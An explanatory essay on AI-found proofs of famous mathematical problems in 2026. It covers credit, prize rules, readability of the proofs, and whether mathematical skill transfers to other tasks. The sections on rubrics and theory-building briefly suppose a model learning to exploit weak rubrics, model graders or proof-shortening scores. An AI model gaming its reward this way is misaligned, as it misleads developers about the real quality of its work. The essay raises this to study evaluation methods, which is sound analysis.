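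The Yang–Mills committee complained that OpenAI's proof didn't properly credit earlier work. The complaint involved no dispute over private data. Lean's kernel will accept a file that rebuilds somebody's construction from the axioms without naming its inventor. In their statement, Douglas and colleagues didn't name the uncredited authors or estimate how much of the construction those authors had contributed. They plan to check the other proofs they assess for fair attribution as well as correctness.

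### A human proof of the same hypothesis?

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, published on 20 November, also had human help. Alpöge says he steered Claude towards a setting where two ideas could be combined, and that Claude then went far beyond him. The proof also uses published theorems, and Rubinstein's draft guide to the argument includes a census of them.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo. It proposes a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis from the zeta function to related functions. In his *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil described the work as "all human, with no AI". The number theorist Brian Conrad had been checking it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. The plan had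 been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing the manuscript and showing it to more experts before it was announced. Masullo said the manuscript reflected 12 years of work, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026).

Quanta Magazine reported that many number theorists were withholding judgement because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Masullo worked on several years earlier had failed. On 23 November, Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post drawing on Scientific American's reporting, quoted Conrad as saying the manuscript was still "undergoing major revision". Experts couldn't yet judge whether its method works.

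The AI proof doesn't settle whether Masullo's method works, because a 940-page argument can reach a true conclusion through a false step. Vakil hoped that people would formalise the manuscript, and Lean users soon began to discuss what that would involve. A complete formal proof that closely followed Masullo's argument would establish that the method works.

If Masullo's proof is right, one person proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI in about 12 years, so it was not beyond human capacity. Alpöge and Claude's proof would then be evidence that AI can make such a discovery sooner. That could still be superhuman by the definition that compares a few hours of computing with a decade of human work. To apply that definition, we would need to know how long Claude took and how much of the search Alpöge directed.

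People had tried to prove the hypothesis since the nineteenth century, which is good evidence that it was extremely hard. But even if Masullo's proof is wrong, somebody might have succeeded without AI later, say in 2040. Nobody can find out by waiting now, because future mathematicians can read the AI proof. That makes the date of Masullo's draft important. If the final version contains a new idea, readers can check the draft and Claude's proof to see where it may have come from.

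### Who could receive a Clay prize?

Passing a kernel's check isn't enough to win one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a solution must first appear in a refereed journal or an equivalent outlet. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must broadly accept the solution, before the institute asks a committee of experts to examine it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010.

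The rules also have a clause on earlier work, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon. The institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on previously published insights, and it may mention the people who published them in the prize citation or recommend that they share the award. theHigherGeometer imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The clause would be harder to apply to Buckmaster and Alpöge, who published their Euler result two days after OpenAI's agents found their proof but a day before the company released it.

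Perelman declined his prize, objecting that the institute hadn't also given it to Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, and the prizes for the problems solved with AI remained unclaimed on 3 December.

In September the institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it didn't say who would receive the credit. On 4 December, two weeks after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it addressed the use of computers more directly in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It acknowledged that formal proof was much less developed when it wrote the rules, but said that their principles still hold. It wants correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows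 from understanding", and it sees value in an unhurried process. It called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but expects that a rigorous human understanding will be arduous to reach.

### What mathematicians asked AI companies to disclose

After the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Vakil. They accept no payment for the work and have no power over any company's decisions.

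On 21 September OpenAI announced, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group's urgent first task was to advise on how a company should release such results. It asked mathematicians and received over 600 replies. In its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use.

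When companies do so anyway, the group wants any paper that a responsible mathematician fully understands to follow the usual route of preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody yet understands a paper, the group asks the company to search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. This would give earlier authors credit without anyone having to prove that the model had copied them.

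The group also asks for a record of how the company obtained each result. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on this advice for its release of 6 October. The table compares the main requests with what OpenAI provided. The figures come from Leech and colleagues' account of the release.

| The advisory group's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Described only as an internal frontier model |
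| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning | Provided for ten proofs |
| Give the time taken and the estimated cost | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted, but not the full list |
| Formalise the proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent |
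| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | A GitHub repository, with procedures for revisions and citations |
| Cite earlier sources of the ideas | A commitment to improve citations in future releases |

The total of 4,000 was an improvement on OpenAI's August announcement, which did not include the number of failures. But AHM accused the company of ignoring the group's central request by again testing advanced problems on a private model. In late October the group itself objected when OpenAI withheld further proofs while scientists the company had approached worked on them. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer, the group wrote that understanding should develop in the open, "with everyone given the same access".

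The missing prompts matter most for judging how much people contributed. According to OpenAI, most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If the prompt contained only the problem, the model did nearly all the work that wasn't already in the literature. But a single prompt can also contain a proof strategy, a list of useful papers or a warning about an approach that had already failed. Readers can't see what the prompts contained for more than 350 of the 372 results.

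## What does proving theorems leave out of mathematics?

The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16, or 4². One proof goes step by step. The claim is true for n = 1, and if the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². Another proof uses a picture, in which a square of n rows of n dots grows into the next square when you add an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots along two of its sides.

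Both proofs are correct, but the picture makes it easier to see why the first n odd numbers add up to a square. It also suggests a similar theorem about cubes. Adding a shell of 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks around three faces of an n × n × n cube makes the next larger cube, so the running totals of 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on are all cubes. A kernel can check that these proofs are correct, but it can't measure how much each one explains.

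### Are theorems a by-product?

William Thurston, a geometer who won a Fields Medal, argued in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians' real achievement is advancing human understanding of mathematics. He thought that asking how they prove theorems was misleading because it assumes that progress consists of proving theorems.

One of Thurston's examples was the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to a finite but huge number of cases and having a computer check them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recalls that this started a long debate over whether a proof that no human can survey is a proof at all. Thurston thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that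 the theorem was true. Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) notes that philosophers of mathematics have traditionally asked what justifies a claim to knowledge. A kernel's check is an excellent justification, but it doesn't give people the understanding Thurston had in mind.

People often quote Thurston's essay without its context. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) explains that he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and cited his work on three-dimensional spaces, for which he never published a full proof. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn said that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about assuming that the informal explanations that satisfied him would be enough for others. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor point out in *As Thurston Says* that equally distinguished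 mathematicians who work with computers describe a very different practice. These critics are right that Thurston doesn't speak for everyone. But Jaffe and Quinn wanted complete proofs partly so that more people could understand the results, and a proof that nobody can read doesn't help with that.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes the theorem he ranks as his second best, which was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it simple to express. One of those definitions was later key to his solution of a classical conjecture about reflection groups, published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2015. Bessis complains that the profession gives no credit for definitions and less than none for explanations. His example also shows how much definitions and theorems depend on each other, since the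 best evidence that his definition was good is that it helped him solve the conjecture.

Even if understanding is the aim, an unreadable proof could be a useful start, because people or AI systems could shorten and explain it later. Mathematicians already do this with one another's work. Klainerman and his colleagues have a proof that black holes are stable, in papers totaling well over 2,000 pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter, more conceptual proof. Two AI proofs from the autumn of 2026 show how much proofs can be shortened and explained in a few weeks.

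### Explaining the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge's four-page note on the Riemann hypothesis describes how he and Claude found the proof, but only the Lean code contains the full argument. He wrote in the note that a written version had run to over 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that he had been joking and the real figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). At five minutes a page, reading 60,000 pages would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

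Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that the note contained "nonsensical statements". He also objected that relying on Lean reduces a proof to symbols that follow the rules. He said the object of mathematics is the question "why?", and "this doesn't answer it at all".

Volunteers began to map the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day it appeared. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into 14 components. The proof uses a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to y, minus the expected size of that count. A zero of the zeta function with real part β makes this difference swing by an amount that grows like y to the power β. Ignoring constant factors, a zero with real part 0.6 would produce swings of about 10¹² near y = 10²⁰, compared with about 10¹⁰ for a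 zero with real part 1/2.

The proof shows that suitable combinations of these differences never rise much above y^(1/2) over long ranges of y, and that such ranges occur however large y gets. An upper bound is enough because the swings have to go up as well as down. The bound excludes zeros with real part above 1/2, and the symmetry of the zeta function excludes those with real part below 1/2.

The hard part is proving the upper bound. The proof uses chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain for numbers near x has about √x lifts, or about ten billion when x is 10²⁰.

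Rubinstein wrote his guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. The guide uses the language of classical number theory to show how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the upper bound, and relies on published theorems for the other estimates it needs. It reduces the bound itself to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and states which facts it takes from the Lean proof. The kernels have accepted the whole theorem, so the gaps are in the explanation, not in the formal proof. Someone still has to confirm that each hypothesis matches what the Lean code proves.

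On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) simplified the last part of the argument further. It derived the hypothesis from a bound on the average of a related sum, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. In the first twelve days, these accounts made the route from the main arithmetic bound to the hypothesis much clearer, but left the proof of the bound itself in Lean.

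Twelve days is very little time for a proof of this size, and there is plenty of interest. Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre when Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge on 1 December. Alpöge expects short arguments to follow fairly quickly.

AI has already helped to shorten the Lean code, but the shortest version isn't the easiest to read. The edition for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) asks whether researchers could measure the distance between a machine's proof and human-style arguments, and whether relating the proof to the closest such argument would make it easier to understand.

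AI can also write good explanations of familiar mathematics. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) at the request of Casey Dunn of Yale University. It is an interactive website that starts from a simple sum and builds up to the zeta function. Textbooks have explained most of that material for decades. Explaining a proof that no person yet understands is much harder, because nobody can easily tell whether the explanation is right.

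### The Unique Games proof

A unique game is a puzzle about colouring the points of a network. Each link has a rule that pairs up the colours, so the colour at one end determines the colour allowed at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it easily by choosing a colour for one point, following the rules from link to link, and trying another starting colour if two rules give the same point different colours.

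The puzzle is much harder when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. Suppose that in some puzzles a colouring can satisfy 99 per cent of the rules, while in others no colouring satisfies more than 1 per cent. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough colours, telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. The conjecture matters, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, because it implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard technique does is NP-hard.

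OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture, with a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. That night she texted him that the paper felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". It cited earlier results without discussing why they could be used despite known obstacles, and many of the citations seemed irrelevant. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked GPT-6 Astra for the basic properties of one component, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper.

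The component that surprised Moshkovitz most was a new code. Proofs of this kind replace a point's colour with a much longer string of symbols, which a test can check by reading only a few of them. The proof must show that correct strings usually pass and that any string that passes often is close to a correct one. The second property is called soundness. Researchers had mostly tried established codes, and she called the new one "alien craziness" but added that there was a lot to learn from the aliens. She also suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist, and because she now knew the theorem was true, she could look for one without the risk of trying to prove a false statement.

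About five weeks later, a recording of her three-hour talk on the proof was on YouTube. According to Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she explains where earlier attempts got stuck and how the new tree-based code gets around their limitations. She doesn't reach the soundness analysis, and other experts are writing fuller accounts.

This is good evidence that people can learn from a badly written AI proof. But someone who had studied the problem for years took weeks to explain it. If each of the 372 October results needed five weeks of one expert's time, the total would be about 36 years. Many experts could work in parallel, and some results are easier, but a few have probably received far more attention than the rest ever will.

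### Choosing questions

OpenAI's agents solved problems that people had already posed, as did the system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. It says that if such a polynomial's value varies by a reasonable amount, some single input must have a noticeable influence on it. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) explains that he and Andris Ambainis posed the question in 2009 because they could show that a positive answer would limit what quantum computers can do. People had therefore found the question and a reason to care about it 17 years before an AI system found the proof.

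Klainerman argues that people should also have asked whether fluid flows stay smooth for all starting conditions outside some exceptional set. He expects the Navier–Stokes solutions that OpenAI's agents built to be highly unstable, though nobody has shown this. If he is right, a tiny change in the starting conditions would prevent the blow-up, so the result would reveal little about real fluids. He would rather know the answer to his own question, which he considers far beyond both people and AI.

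It's unclear how well AI can choose good questions, because its operators rarely ask it to. The evidence that it chooses badly is mostly the opinion of experts such as Kevin Buzzard and the experience of researchers who train systems to invent conjectures. Experts could rank questions without knowing whether they came from a person or an AI, but a fair test would take years because they would have to wait to see which questions proved fruitful. Klainerman expects people to keep choosing the questions, while Jacob Tsimerman expects AI to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years.

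### Making definitions and building theories

The tree-based code in the Unique Games proof is probably the best evidence that AI can make useful definitions. The proof required an object with certain properties, and the model invented one that specialists found unfamiliar but worth studying. Bessis's definitions, by contrast, gave other people a language for a whole subject, much of which others later put into a 700-page book. The new code could become as useful, but researchers will only find out by trying it on other problems.

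Klainerman argues against expecting more, on the grounds that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced a new concept. This argument is weak when applied to models that also learn by trial and error, since they can develop methods that were never in the texts. It also fits badly with the evidence, because Moshkovitz knew the literature on codes very well and didn't recognise the new code.

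His argument about theories is stronger. The quadratic formula solves equations that contain x², and people spent centuries looking for a similar formula for x⁵. Niels Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois then studied the symmetries of equations' solutions and developed a theory that explains which equations can be solved this way. It shows why x⁵ − 2 = 0 can be solved with roots but x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 can't. Galois's theory transformed algebra, and mathematicians now seldom read Abel's proof. Once Abel had settled the original question, a system rewarded only for answers would have had no reason to develop Galois's theory.

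Klainerman asks what score an optimisation program could have used to discover algebra or calculus. A partial answer is that developers could reward a theory for shortening many known proofs or for making new theorems easier to prove, and a kernel could check both. A system might exploit such a score with compact but useless definitions, much as the compact Riemann proof is shorter but harder to read. In the October release, Aaronson noted a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers that takes a completely different approach from the previous record. A new method can be the beginning of a theory, but nobody yet knows whether this one will be.

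### Judging what is interesting

In 1978 John McKay noticed that 196,884 = 196,883 + 1. The first number appears in a series that number theorists had studied since the nineteenth century. The second is the smallest number of dimensions in which the Monster, the largest of the sporadic groups, acts as a set of symmetries. McKay suspected that this was not a coincidence, and the search for an explanation led to the "moonshine" conjecture, which Richard Borcherds proved in 1992.

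A language model is trained on text about so many subjects that it might find such connections more often than people do. It would also find an enormous number of coincidences and would need a way to filter them out. Researchers could train models to predict which results mathematicians will later cite, but citations partly measure fashion, and a model trained on them might undervalue an idea like McKay's until other people adopted it. Experts also disagree about which results matter. Thomas Bloom counted several AI results among the most important on famous problems, while Klainerman thinks a fixation on famous problems can be counterproductive.

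### Should AI formalise all of mathematics?

Until recently, formal libraries grew too slowly to catch up with published mathematics. Kontorovich (2025) explains in *The Shape of Math To Come* that if both grow exponentially but mathematics grows at a higher rate, the share of mathematics in the libraries keeps shrinking. If mathematics grew by 4 per cent a year and the libraries by 3 per cent, for instance, that share would halve in about 72 years. Kontorovich couldn't even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, and he saw AI as the only way to make the libraries grow faster than mathematics.

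AI can now write millions of lines of Lean in days, and some enthusiasts want to formalise everything as quickly as possible. Seven experts in formal proof, including Jeremy Avigad and Buzzard, sympathise with the goal but are alarmed by the hurry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they say that formal code has little value if nobody uses it, and that a bad formalisation of known results is worse than none. They fear a rushed project could waste millions of dollars, discourage careful work and set the field back by decades.

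Avigad and colleagues' main example is Math Inc.'s formal proof about sphere packing. A human team was already working on the eight-dimensional case when the company stepped in with AI in February 2026. The team tried to clean up the AI's code but found it easier to start again, still with plenty of help from AI. Similarly, Buzzard praised Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem but is continuing with his own version of a more modern proof. Nobody seriously doubted either theorem, so the formal proofs were useful only if people could learn from them or build on them. They make an exception for the Navier–Stokes proof, because its Lean version removed real doubt about the result.

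The warning may exaggerate how hard bad code is to repair. Taylor reports that the quality of AI-written Lean improved greatly between February and November, and rewriting the Riemann proof took only five days. But a proof that few people reuse is much easier to replace than a definition that thousands of later theorems depend on. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) likewise concludes that producing proofs is not enough to create formal mathematics that a community can trust and reuse.

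Taylor also describes a project closer to what Avigad and colleagues want. His collaborator David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to build a Lean library for Banach lattices, which are spaces whose elements have both a size and an order. He put the core theory into the library within two months and then taught others to contribute. In this approach, AI writes most of the code while a person guides the definitions and statements. It's slower than full automation, but the people who will use the library help design it.

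### What would be left for mathematicians?

Klainerman thinks that even if AI did all the proving, mathematicians would still have their central creative work of deciding what matters and developing the concepts that make the answers illuminating. He hopes to start from AI proofs and look for the ideas that unify them. He wrote this before Alpöge's announcement, when he considered the full automation of proof "still far from today's reality". His argument doesn't depend on that judgment, which looks too cautious now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved.

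Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember that proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest human mental endeavour. He compares it to "Move 37", a startling move that a DeepMind program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Klainerman could accept that AI is ahead at proving theorems and still be right about the rest of mathematical work. He disagrees more sharply with Tsimerman, who expects AI to take over the rest as well.

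The argument has practical consequences for people at the start of their careers. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 of them, about 85 per cent graduate students and the rest postdocs. The three researchers who ran the survey, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected responses through an online form from 17 September to 8 October. Colleagues forwarded the form to department mailing lists, and it spread through group chats. Respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and the majority worked in pure mathematics.

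About 186 of the 266 people who answered the question (69.9 per cent) said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, so the figure isn't an estimate for the whole profession. The researchers call the survey an informal temperature check. The figure also doesn't show how much people's plans had changed. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 per cent counts the same as someone whose chance fell from 90 to 10.

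In their written answers, some respondents described what they feared losing. One thought mathematics used to have two sides, solving and explaining, and that people were being left with only the explaining. Another had written up proofs that AI discovered and thought the results were nice, but added, "I am not proud of them."

Klainerman worries about how new mathematicians will learn. Doctoral students usually begin by understanding and extending other people's work, and AI can now do much of this for them. One respondent's first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed. AI could easily do them today, but the respondent wants supervisors to keep giving students such projects. If supervisors stop, fewer people may gain the years of experience that Moshkovitz needed to explain the Unique Games proof.

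## Does skill at checkable problems carry over to other tasks?

To find a long proof, a system has to split a problem into parts, detect when a step fails and abandon approaches that aren't working. Planning an experiment or drafting a contract takes similar skills. One might therefore expect a system that is very good at proofs to be good at most other intellectual work too.

The way developers train models suggests that skill at checkable problems may not carry over to other tasks. If models improve fastest where a program can reward them, as Karpathy argues, they could become far better at mathematics than at anything that is hard to check. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* counts formally verified deduction among the scientific tasks at which AI is already superhuman, but holds that people are still better at identifying questions that are important "rather than merely tractable".

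### Training on mathematics alone

The two expectations differ over what happens to a model trained only on mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other tasks. The models differed in too many ways for the researchers to tell why, so they ran a controlled experiment starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with about 14 billion parameters.

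The researchers trained the model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, limited to those with the right final answer. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. Each score in the table is an average over four benchmarks, in per cent.

| Kind of task | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
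|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and spotting false claims | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Imitation more than halved the model's score on the general tasks, while reinforcement learning raised it. The evidence that reasoning is general is weaker than it looks, because a single benchmark accounts for about two thirds of the gain in the middle row. The score on that benchmark, a set of planning questions, rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent. Without it, reinforcement learning raised the average for science, medicine and coding from 36.6 to 46.2 per cent, and imitation raised it by less than one point.

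A jump as large as the one in planning may come partly from the model learning the answer format. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the untrained model scored only 13 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, largely because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Training it to imitate worked examples raised the score to 55 per cent, mostly by teaching it the format. Reinforcement learning on a different task, finding counterexamples that a program could check, then added ten points. Those ten points are better evidence of transfer than the first 42, but only of transfer from one kind of mathematics to another.

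Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. By one of their measures, imitation shifted the model's internal activity on mathematics problems more than twice as far as reinforcement learning did. But on the general tasks, where the scores differed most, the two shifts were almost equal (38.2 and 36.9), so this measure explains little of the difference in scores. Their comparison of the models' word choices supports the explanation better. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the use of connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed the use of many words unrelated to the task.

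Later studies also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics does little harm to performance on other tasks, but they found smaller benefits. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), scores for general reasoning and coding stayed level or rose slightly. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that models kept a balanced mix of skills but gained little outside mathematics.

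*When Domains Interact* (2026) tested whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects, and whether training on other subjects helps with mathematics. Its experiments used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by about 20 points whichever subject it was trained on, but its scores on logic and puzzles rose mainly when it was trained on those subjects. One possible reason is that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and any practice at reasoning helped it use that knowledge.

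These experiments used models far smaller than the strongest of 2026. Most of the tests also had answers that a program could score, whether the subject was chemistry or code. The experiments show that some skill carries over between checkable tasks, but they don't settle whether it carries over to tasks without an answer key.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge ideas for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model reads both proposals and predicts which one that researcher preferred.

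A coin toss would match the preferences half the time. Scores from other researchers matched them in 77 per cent of cases, or 83 per cent by a stricter measure that covers only 50 of the pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although agents running a version of it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture a month earlier. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…*, 2026).

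With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will, 19 times out of 20, score between about 40 and 60 per cent. The test is therefore too small to rank the models reliably, but it does show that most of them fall well short of 77 per cent.

It is less clear that the researchers were right. Nobody carried out the projects to see which ones succeeded, so a model could be marked wrong for disagreeing with a researcher who was mistaken. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web.

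Claude Opus 4.8 also scored near chance on TASTE, yet it did well at safety research when a benchmark could measure the results. In August 2026 Anthropic had agents built on it work on ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a remedy, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes and checked its score before trying again. The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. An agent that can test many ideas doesn't need to know in advance which one is good, but on TASTE a model has to give its verdict before anyone has run an experiment.

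The advantage of testing shrinks when experiments take a lot of computing. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and at most 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful processor. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt at each problem.

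Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline by a factor of 2.3, meaning it needed about 43 per cent as much computing to reach the same score. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is better than the experts. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs. So a model can judge well which experiment to run next, at least when somebody has set the problem and every experiment returns a score.

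Choosing the problem is harder to test. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, asked them to propose new research, and measured how closely more than 90,000 proposals matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but did much worse at matching their concrete approaches. Unlike TASTE, this test has an objective answer, but it rewards resemblance to what people did, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else had thought of would score badly.

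frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, uses the term "number-go-up tasks" for work with a score that anyone can verify. Developers could hand many such tasks to AI, but people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

### Rubrics and model graders

Developers have tried to produce a similar score for open-ended work. In a rubric, experts list what a good answer should contain and give each item a weight. A model grader then checks the items one by one. If item i has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 when the answer satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the score is

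Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the reader to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets the first and last requirements would earn 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues proposed using such scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

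A rubric splits one vague judgement into several smaller ones, much as a formal proof splits an argument into small steps. Unlike a proof, which is correct if every step follows the rules, an answer can satisfy every item in a rubric and still be bad. For example, the chest-pain answer might also recommend a dangerous drug that the rubric's author never thought of. A model grader can also misjudge individual items, and a model can learn to exploit both weaknesses during training.

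Baig and colleagues measured how much a rubric helps models judge. They tested five models on TASTE without guidance, with the rubric they had given the human researchers, and with both the rubric and examples of the researchers' preferences.

| Model | No guidance | Rubric | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 41% |
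| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 66% |

The rubric raised all five scores, though three of the gains were too small to distinguish from luck. Adding examples helped two models and hurt Opus 5. Judging by the explanations the models wrote, examples are unreliable because models often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning what made a proposal good.

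The models also made mistakes that had nothing to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change the probability a model gave one of them by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models often focused on how well each answered it, although the rubric told judges not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60 per cent, it was right on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so better test design could close part of the gap with people.

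### Paid freelance work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests whether AI can do work that people pay for. AI agents receive real freelance projects that a human professional has already completed, and people judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

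This index has no separate human score, because the professional's work is the standard. If a second, equally skilled professional redid every project, unbiased judges would rate the new version at least as good as the original in at least half of the cases, since ties count as passes. Human parity is therefore somewhere above 50 per cent and probably well below 100, so Fable 5.2 is closer to it than its score alone suggests.

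This rapid progress counts against the strongest form of the second expectation, that AI improves only where a program can check its work. But it doesn't show that mathematics was the cause, because developers may have trained their models directly on similar projects, with people or model graders judging the results. The models also became better at using software.

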